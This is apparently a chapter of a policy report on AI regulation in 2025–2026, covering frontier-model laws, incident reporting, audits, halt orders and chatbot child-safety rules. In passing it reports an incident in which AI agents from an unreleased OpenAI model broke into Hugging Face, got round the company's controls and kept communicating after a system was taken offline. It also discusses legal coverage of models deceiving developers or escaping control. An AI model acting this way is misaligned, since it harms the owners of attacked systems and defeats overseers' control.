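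### What legislatures pass

California and New York have each passed a law on frontier models and another on companion chatbots, which suggests that fear of catastrophe does not simply displace other concerns.

One possible case of displacement came in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter of two bills on children's use of chatbots, shortly after approving California's frontier law. But his stated reason was that the bill was broad enough to "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He had also vetoed a stricter frontier bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. In both areas he rejected a demanding bill and signed a milder one, which looks more like caution about regulating AI than a preference for addressing one kind of harm over another.

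The European Union may be a better example, though fear of extinction does not seem to have driven its decisions. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, while the duties for general-purpose models already apply. Someone who loses a job because of a biased algorithm therefore has to wait longer for protection. But the EU presented the delay as a way to simplify its rules for business, and the same reform added the ban on "nudify" tools.

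British history also suggests that legislatures can neglect everyday harms even when they pay little attention to catastrophic risk. Ritchie and colleagues describe how official discussion from 2016 to 2022 was mostly about bias, transparency and similar problems. Britain passed no general law on AI in those years. In 2016, a Commons committee worried about bias but wanted more study before any regulation. Two years later, a Lords committee dismissed superintelligence, called the real risks "more mundane", and decided that existing regulation was enough.

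### What testing bodies and funders do

The evidence of displacement is better in the government bodies that test AI. In November 2023 the US government held a workshop to plan its new AI Safety Institute. Serena Oduro, who works on policy at the research group Data & Society, attended. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), she recalls asking for every working group to address concerns such as discrimination. That didn't happen, and the one proposed group on society and technology became a group on safety and security. This was under President Biden, well before the Trump administration changed the institute's direction.

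In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). His examples left out discrimination and harm to children, but they also left out loss of human control, the main worry of people who fear extinction. The priority had become national security, which overlaps only partly with catastrophic risk.

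Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its new remit still covered other everyday harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

Frontier testing hasn't clearly benefited from the American change either. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the White House implemented a new executive order. One director had left within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned in July. Later in the year the government renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

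By November the centre still had no permanent head and was still not publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials told AP that the government had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, complained that treating model safety as a national security issue overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the government's work on frontier risks, so people worried about either kind of harm have reason to object to it.

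Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports the views of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI. She argues that talk of future autonomous machines and of rivalry between countries draws attention away from discrimination and the power of a few companies.

AP puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Character.AI was losing almost that much every month before its bankruptcy. With so little money, hiring even a few child psychiatrists would mean noticeably fewer frontier tests, so the two kinds of testing compete inside the centre. But doubling its budget would cost the US government very little, and would do more for either kind of testing than winning the argument over how to divide the present $10 million.

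Product testing has no comparable budget because watchdogs, universities, regulators and private auditors each do some of it. It is therefore impossible to say how much money goes to each kind of testing, or whether one has grown at the other's expense.

Grants from private foundations don't suggest that the 2023 warnings about human extinction from AI drove funders away from work on everyday harms, though they are only partial evidence. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings had first made headlines, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million to efforts focused on AI's present harms. Those efforts include much besides testing, and the figures are three years old.

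### Could visible harms crowd out rarer ones?

The opposite worry is that visible harms will get all the attention. When a teenager dies after talking to a chatbot, the public can learn who died, and the family may hire a lawyer. Nobody can identify the people a prevented epidemic would have killed, so a legislator who responds to the public's most immediate concerns may never work on preventing one.

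The AI Security Institute's work on cyberattacks shows what might be lost if governments focused less on catastrophic risk. In 2023, when *Nature* called for less talk of doomsday, no serious attack by an AI agent was known. If Britain had waited for one before building its tests, it would have had no earlier results to compare with those of Mythos Preview in 2026. Hiring experts and developing good tests takes years, so a government that starts only after the first disaster will spend those years without good tests.

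The incidents of 2026 strengthen this worry, since agents broke into real systems after years of warnings that many people considered science fiction. But they don't show that the more extreme warnings are correct, or that attention to chatbots drew effort away from other risks. The same states passed both kinds of law. For now, the evidence for displacement in this direction is as weak as the evidence that talk of extinction reduces the public's concern about bias.

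### Child-safety campaigners as allies

Some campaigners think the two causes can help each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They cite evidence that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigns about harms that feel close may win political support for safety rules when warnings of extinction can't.

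Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* describes the practical case for an alliance. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares chatbots to car seats, which manufacturers have to test before children use them. He thinks a general duty to find out what a product does wrong and prevent it would also help against weapons and loss of control.

Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, adds that flattery and manipulation work on adults too, so measures against these tactics would protect everyone. She favors requiring companies to design products safely from the start, because rules about particular harms don't cover new ones.

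Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is glad that politicians take child safety seriously but worries about "a patchwork of different laws" that each target a different risk. He would prefer federal rules that make frontier companies disclose their safety practices and have them audited, with risks to children as one part of the audit.

Whether the two causes can work together depends on what their campaigners ask for. Mandatory independent audits could serve both. The tests themselves are harder to share, since a psychiatrist who rates a model's replies to teenagers can't tell whether the model could take over a network. Age checks, which Weiss calls the "linchpin" of most rules about children, don't reduce the risks from a model that has no users yet.

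The history of AB 1064 somewhat supports Brundage's doubts. Common Sense Media wanted the original bill, which would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit. The legislature passed a weaker version without the audit system, the part most useful against frontier risks, and Newsom vetoed that version.

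## Which policy tools suit the risks of frontier models?

Government tools for dealing with dangerous models range from making companies publish their plans to ordering them to switch a model off. A heavier tool can prevent more harm, but it also does more damage when officials use it wrongly. Heavier tools don't always replace lighter ones. For example, an order to halt is useless if nobody has told the government that anything is wrong.

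| Tool | Failure it corrects | Law or bill | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety frameworks** | Outsiders can't tell what a company has promised to do | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| **Incident reports and whistleblower protection** | A company learns of a danger and keeps quiet | SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 |
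| **Outside audits** | A company judges its own compliance | Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| **Government testing before release** | A company misjudges what attackers could do with its model | June 2026 executive order; American AI Security Act | Order in force but voluntary; bill not law |
| **Orders to halt** | A company won't stop something dangerous | FRONTIER Act | Bill not law |

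### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written account of which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Companies first published these frameworks voluntarily and could rewrite them at will. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally.

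The bill lets companies decide what to promise. The California State Assembly's analysis of a draft noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written promises, so a company's actual practices may be better or worse than its score.

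Vague promises are also hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" used for decisions as serious as pausing development. SB 53 penalises a company for failing to follow its own framework, so a company that promises less takes a smaller legal risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the law's upper tier.

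The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This speed is a good reason to keep test procedures out of a statute, but a state agency could set minimum standards and update them. In November 2026, California officials and four outside experts recommended that the state do so, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

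### What counts as a catastrophe under SB 53?

SB 53's frameworks deal only with "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines what companies have to plan for. A frontier model must contribute materially to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it

The outcome must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

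The words "arising from a single incident" must apply to deaths too, even though they come directly after the part about property. The same phrase introduces the three kinds of conduct, so if it applied only to property, the law would cover any 51 deaths to which a model contributed in any way. That can't be the intent of a law about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also applies the condition to deaths and injuries.

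The definition therefore depends on the worst single incident, however large the total. If hᵢ is the number of people whom incident i kills or seriously injures, the test is:

max(hᵢ) > 50, rather than h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … > 50

Suppose a chatbot contributes to 100 deaths a year, each in a separate conversation. None of these deaths would count under the law, because each incident involves only one. That would still be true if the chatbot had ten times as many users and contributed to 1,000 deaths, whereas a cyberattack that seriously injured 51 people at once would count.

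Even if a faulty update to the chatbot counted as one incident with many victims, as a lawyer might argue, the harm would still have to involve one of the three kinds of conduct. In California, encouraging suicide is a separate crime from murder.

An earlier draft was broader in this respect. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a threshold of more than 100 victims. The final law halved that threshold but dropped "scheme" and "course of conduct".

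The missing words may matter even for harms the law was meant to cover. Suppose an AI agent, acting without oversight, swindles a million people out of $2,000 each, for a total of $2 billion. The list of conduct includes theft by false pretence, and the draft would have covered this as a scheme. Under the final law, the company could argue that there were a million separate incidents of $2,000 each.

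A law about sudden disasters can reasonably leave gradual harms to other laws, but SB 53 could also miss a disaster that consists of many small crimes. Every year, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature would have to change that definition on its own initiative.

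The definition excludes risks posed by information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't use this exception by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer may know that a model is dangerous long before anyone else does. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

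New York's RAISE Act gives frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state office will oversee these companies.

A short reporting deadline achieves little if the law doesn't cover the incident. Under SB 53, companies must report theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

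The attack on Hugging Face apparently fitted none of these categories. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. There were no known injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents did get round OpenAI's controls, but a company would have plenty of room to argue about whether the conditions on deception were met.

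California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, but none under SB 53. General law may therefore fill the gap, though slowly. Four months after the attack, Bonta's office said OpenAI still hadn't answered its detailed questions. In August, OpenAI had called for California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

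Even a law that covered the attack might not have stopped it, because the attack ended on 13 July and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have expired on 23 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. A prompt report could still have warned other companies to check their own tests, as Anthropic did once it learned what had happened.

It also isn't clear when the reporting period starts. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* points out that SB 53 doesn't define "discover". If an alert like the one that reached OpenAI's staff in June counts as discovery, companies have to investigate quickly. If discovery means understanding what happened, a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

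The public will learn little from the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, partly because attackers could use them to find a company's weaknesses. The emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from January 2027. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the office is doing anything with the reports.

Employees can expose a danger that their company hasn't reported. If an employee shows that protected whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent using the internet would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

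*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. The state's November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees, shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, and expand incident reporting. Expanded reporting is probably more useful than the shorter deadline.

### What Carnegie found in SB 53's first year

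The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for future policy while companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned after the governor vetoed a stricter bill.

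The study focuses on choices California still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how much detail to require in frameworks, and which incident reports to deal with first. It doesn't measure how well companies have complied. It calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California needs to improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's decision on the Hugging Face attack illustrates the second problem.

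Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers. The Carnegie Endowment notes that one now works at the emergency office that receives the reports, and another at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. They know the subject well, but these ties are relevant to judging how heavy a burden the study recommends.

### Outside audits

SB 53 lets the state punish a company that breaks its own framework, but the state must first learn of the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Regular audits would give the state more dependable evidence.

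Illinois's SB 315 has rules similar to California's and also requires independent audits of safety compliance. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers, but the first audits may be due later, which would give companies longer to prepare.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The November recommendations would go further by making independent testing mandatory throughout training, development and deployment.

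The usefulness of an audit depends on the standard it applies. If a company writes in its framework that it "may consider" a pause, an auditor can truthfully report that the company complied by considering one and then continuing. Mandatory audits therefore make more sense alongside minimum standards than as a check on each company's own promises.

Auditors also have reason to go easy on their clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A company that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor next time or give the same one less access.

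The November recommendations include licensing auditors and perhaps having state officials assign them to companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. These measures would make it harder for a company to seek out a friendly auditor. They wouldn't create more experts, though, and an auditor who hopes to work for an AI company may still hesitate to offend it.

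### Government testing before release

Some dangers are hard for outside auditors to judge because the relevant knowledge is secret. An intelligence agency may know which weaknesses foreign hackers are looking for, or how close a hostile group is to making a weapon. It can't tell a private company everything it knows, but it can test a model with that knowledge in mind.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up voluntary tests of frontier models. According to MeriTalk, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

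The government uses classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities to decide which models the arrangement covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

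Some of the secrecy is justified, because published test questions could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. As a compromise, the federation proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearances check the evaluation standards. This would take more time and money, but the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. They also don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess.

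A voluntary scheme can also miss the company that most needs testing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would test whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

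If the best downloadable models are about four months behind the frontier, a full sixty-day review could use up half of a new model's lead over them. A company that substantially modified its model every two months could spend almost the whole year under review, so the burden depends heavily on which modifications count as substantial. But testers need time too. Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

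Companies might respond to mandatory review by withholding models from countries that require it. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that companies have sometimes released models there late or not at all. Safety rules may not have been the reason, since companies must also comply with privacy and competition law. The threat of withholding models would be weaker in the United States, where the leading companies are based and have many of their customers.

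The bill lets a company release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but if the NSA has too few testers to finish on time, companies will be able to release dangerous models.

The workload needn't be large. If eight companies each submitted four models a year, there would be 32 reviews, with about three under way at a time if each took 30 days and about five if each took 60. Expertise is the harder problem, because the NSA specialises in codes and computer networks and would need other agencies' help with biology. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, but the government could still hire some of them to help.

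In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

The European Union has binding rules but doesn't require government approval before release. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the code of practice must also send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15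 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

A review before release also comes too late for dangers that arise during development. Neither the executive order nor the American AI Security Act would necessarily have led anyone to examine the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack before it did damage.

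### Orders to halt

The FRONTIER Act would cover the use of models inside a company. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in June 2026, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if this "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

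An emergency order is meant for a company that can't or won't stop in time. It would have been of little use against the July attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, and if it had known, it could have stopped the runs itself. An order makes most sense when a company knows about a danger but disagrees with the government about how serious it is, or fears that rivals will overtake it if it stops.

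The power to block a model could also do harm. Hospitals and companies may depend on the model, and defenders may be using it to fight an attack when the order arrives. A government could use a safety order to punish a company it dislikes. But officials already blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for a time in June 2026, and they could do so again even without a new law. A well-written law could at least specify what evidence they need and how a company can appeal.

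California's November recommendations include safeguards of this kind. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control before issuing an order. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift it when the danger had passed and investigate afterwards. A mistaken order would still harm the company until a court acted, but if a court had to approve the order first, the harm it was meant to prevent might occur before the court ruled.

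Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down. This requirement could be useful even if no official ever ordered a shutdown. OpenAI might have learned from a rehearsal before July that taking one system offline wouldn't stop its agents from communicating.

The recommendations would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. The state could impose a limit before an emergency. Deciding where to set it is difficult because AI companies already use models to write much of their code. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would at least give the state something to measure.

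None of this is law yet. California's legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). In Washington, the American AI Security Act was still with House committees in mid-November. That bill and the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless they pass first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president, so any new law will probably need support from both parties.

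The EU has the power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. As with the American proposals, an order can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. An order against a downloadable model would therefore have to come before release, when most of the evidence of danger comes from tests.

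## Which policy tools suit the harms of consumer products?

Once a product has users, a government can use more than test results. It can read complaints, question the company and punish it for past injuries. Lawsuits and fines would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, but they can make a chatbot safer for later users. Most of the new measures concern chatbots and children.

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Status in December 2026 |
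|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 243** | A protocol for users in crisis; break reminders for known minors | In force since January 2026; SB 1119 replaces its rules for minors |
| **California's AB 1064** | No companion chatbots for minors if certain harms are foreseeable | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| **California's SB 1119** | Risk assessments, age checks, time limits and audits | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 |
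| **New York's law on unsafe companion features** | No simulated friendship, flattery or ten other features for minors | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **GUARD Act (US Congress)** | Age verification; no AI companions for minors | Bill not law |
| **China's rules on human-like AI services** | Safety duties for services that imitate human company | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| **Canada's Bill C-34** | Safety duties for consumer chatbots and social media | Bill, introduced in June 2026 |

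### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product. It works best when the victim, the product and the injury are easy to identify. Families who sue over chatbots usually allege a defective design or a failure to warn. Under one of California's tests for design defects, the family has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

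Chatbot cases often have unusually good evidence because the company may hold a record of the full conversation. Starting in July 2027, SB 1119 will require a company to keep the relevant records for at least three years if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot.

Product tests can also help a family show that a safer design was possible. Steel and colleagues attacked four chatbots in the same way. They argue that the most resistant ones prove the difference in resistance is a design choice that companies could fix. A lawyer could make the same argument about a chatbot that failed a test its rivals passed.

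Causation is the main obstacle in lawsuits over suicide. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's negligence, though they make exceptions. Statistics don't help individual families much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users of a chatbot would have died by suicide in a year anyway, and that its bad replies cause another 30 deaths. The chance that the chatbot caused any one of the 130 deaths is 30/130, or 23%. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so every family relying on statistics alone would lose, even though the company had caused 30 deaths.

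A family therefore needs evidence about its own case, such as a transcript in which the chatbot talks someone out of seeking help. A regulator could prevent many of the 30 deaths by making the company improve the chatbot's replies, even without knowing which deaths were prevented.

A new EU directive will make some of this easier. It treats software as a product, counts medically recognised psychological damage as an injury, and lets courts presume causation in some cases that are too technical for a victim to prove. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

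Companies can also argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. The judge let her product-liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled before a higher court could review the ruling. The known 2026 rulings in the ChatGPT cases concern procedure, such as whether one suit should wait for another, so they leave the question open.

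The last problem is that people are unlikely to sue over a harm as small as an evening of flattery. SB 1119 lets an injured child sue, but only for serious emotional distress or a financial loss of more than $1,000. It leaves smaller harms to public prosecutors, who can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a careless design affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty for negligence would be $50 million. This penalty grows with the number of children affected, unlike the penalties in California's frontier law.

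### Consumer-protection enforcement

Consumer-protection law lets a state act on behalf of all users. A state attorney general can usually win by showing that a company's claims were likely to mislead people, without proving that the product caused a particular death. The approach suits harms that are widespread but hard to trace to one conversation.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely on these laws. Geo News reports that the states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT treats young users and to recover profits OpenAI made from those it harmed. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that they also allege OpenAI misled people about whether its safety testing was adequate. If that claim goes to trial, the states can compare OpenAI's test results with its advertising. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company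 had added protections for different ages and would keep improving them (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)).

The law usually forbids unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, so a company can't escape it just by promising less in its advertisements. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) treats the eight suits as an attack on the design of ChatGPT as well as its marketing. The suits also ask for limits on AI that improves itself, which are much harder to justify as consumer protection.

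Regulators can also use their powers to gather information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children. The seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Outsiders can't get this information, so the orders could reveal far more than another watchdog test. But such an inquiry doesn't punish anyone and can be slow. The FTC began a similar study of social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

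States have also tried a quicker approach. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies demanding stronger safeguards and more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The letter isn't legally binding, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about the danger.

Social media shows that such enforcement can achieve a lot but may come late. In August 2026, one of the largest social media companies agreed to pay 47 states and several other US jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion and to change its platform, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). By then, children had been using social media for well over a decade.

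### Why rules for hosted content fit chatbots badly

Much internet law assumes that websites store material that someone can inspect. For example, more than 20 US states require age checks on sites where pornography makes up a substantial share of the content, typically a third or more. In *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, Sanderson and Brennen (2025) explain that this threshold can't work for a chatbot, because its replies don't exist until a user asks for them, which leaves no fixed body of content to measure.

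Removal rules are limited because they apply to content that has already been posted, not to the product that made it. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a request from the person depicted. That helps once somebody has posted the image, but deleting it doesn't stop an image generator from making another. Removal also doesn't suit a chatbot's harmful reply to a teenager, because the teenager has already read it and nobody else will see it.

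Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally shields websites from liability for what other people post, also fits chatbots poorly. A chatbot's owner can hardly claim that somebody else posted the reply, although the courts haven't fully settled the matter.

This means that an inspector has to run a product test on a chatbot rather than simply look through its contents. A law that requires such a test should specify which users the testers imitate, how long they talk to the chatbot, what failure rate is acceptable and when a change to the product requires a new test.

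Governments are only beginning to write rules on this basis. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has confirmed that the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots, but Sanderson and Brennen report that Ofcom hadn't worked out exactly how companies should comply. Canada's Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission and set duties specifically for chatbots instead of copying those for social media. Steel and colleagues, who designed their audit around the bill's categories of harm, want it to regulate the finished product that users encounter, including the company's choice of model.

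### Design duties for chatbots

Design duties suit harms that develop during a conversation, such as dependence, delusion and a worsening crisis. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was an early and fairly light version. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A company that knows a user is a minor must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater.

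A reminder every three hours may not appear during a teenager's crisis if the crisis lasts only 40 minutes. The law's reporting requirement, which starts in July 2027, is also weak. Companies must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but a low number could mean either that few users were in crisis or that the software failed to detect them.

SB 1119 is much stricter. The state named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, and OpenAI publicly supported it on the day the governor signed it (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026)). The default settings in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and most memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures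 to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively.

The time limits are probably the most useful part, because safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations. A child can get around the limits by switching to another company's chatbot, but switching at least interrupts the conversation.

California's move from SB 243 to SB 1119 appears to leave a gap in protections for minors. SB 243's rules for minors end when SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't apply until 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). For those six months, companies in California will still need a crisis protocol but won't have to give minors the old reminders or the new time limits.

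New York went further on 28 October 2026. Its law lists 12 "unsafe" features that a chatbot may not use with a minor, including claiming to have human emotions, implying a personal relationship, flattering the minor, and encouraging secrecy. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to almost any general chatbot and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul saying that minors will no longer have chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

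The two laws require different evidence. In New York a feature is unsafe if it appears "at any point" in a conversation, so a tester could in principle prove a violation with one flattering reply. California only requires the company to take reasonable measures, so a single bad reply proves little there. New York's rule is easier to test, but even a careful company will sometimes break it.

The main objection to New York's law is that its terms are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told AP that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define flattery. The law also forbids chatbots from implying that they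 have a professional relationship with the user, which might apply to a homework tutor. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version, arguing that it would in effect ban minors from useful tools.

The attorney general can resolve some of this with regulations that define the terms, but the law's limit on chatbot memory is harder to fix that way. The law bars a chatbot from using health information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. A chatbot that can't use yesterday's mention of suicide is less able to detect that the minor is getting worse. California avoids this problem by letting chatbots retain the information needed to keep a child safe.

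### Age checks

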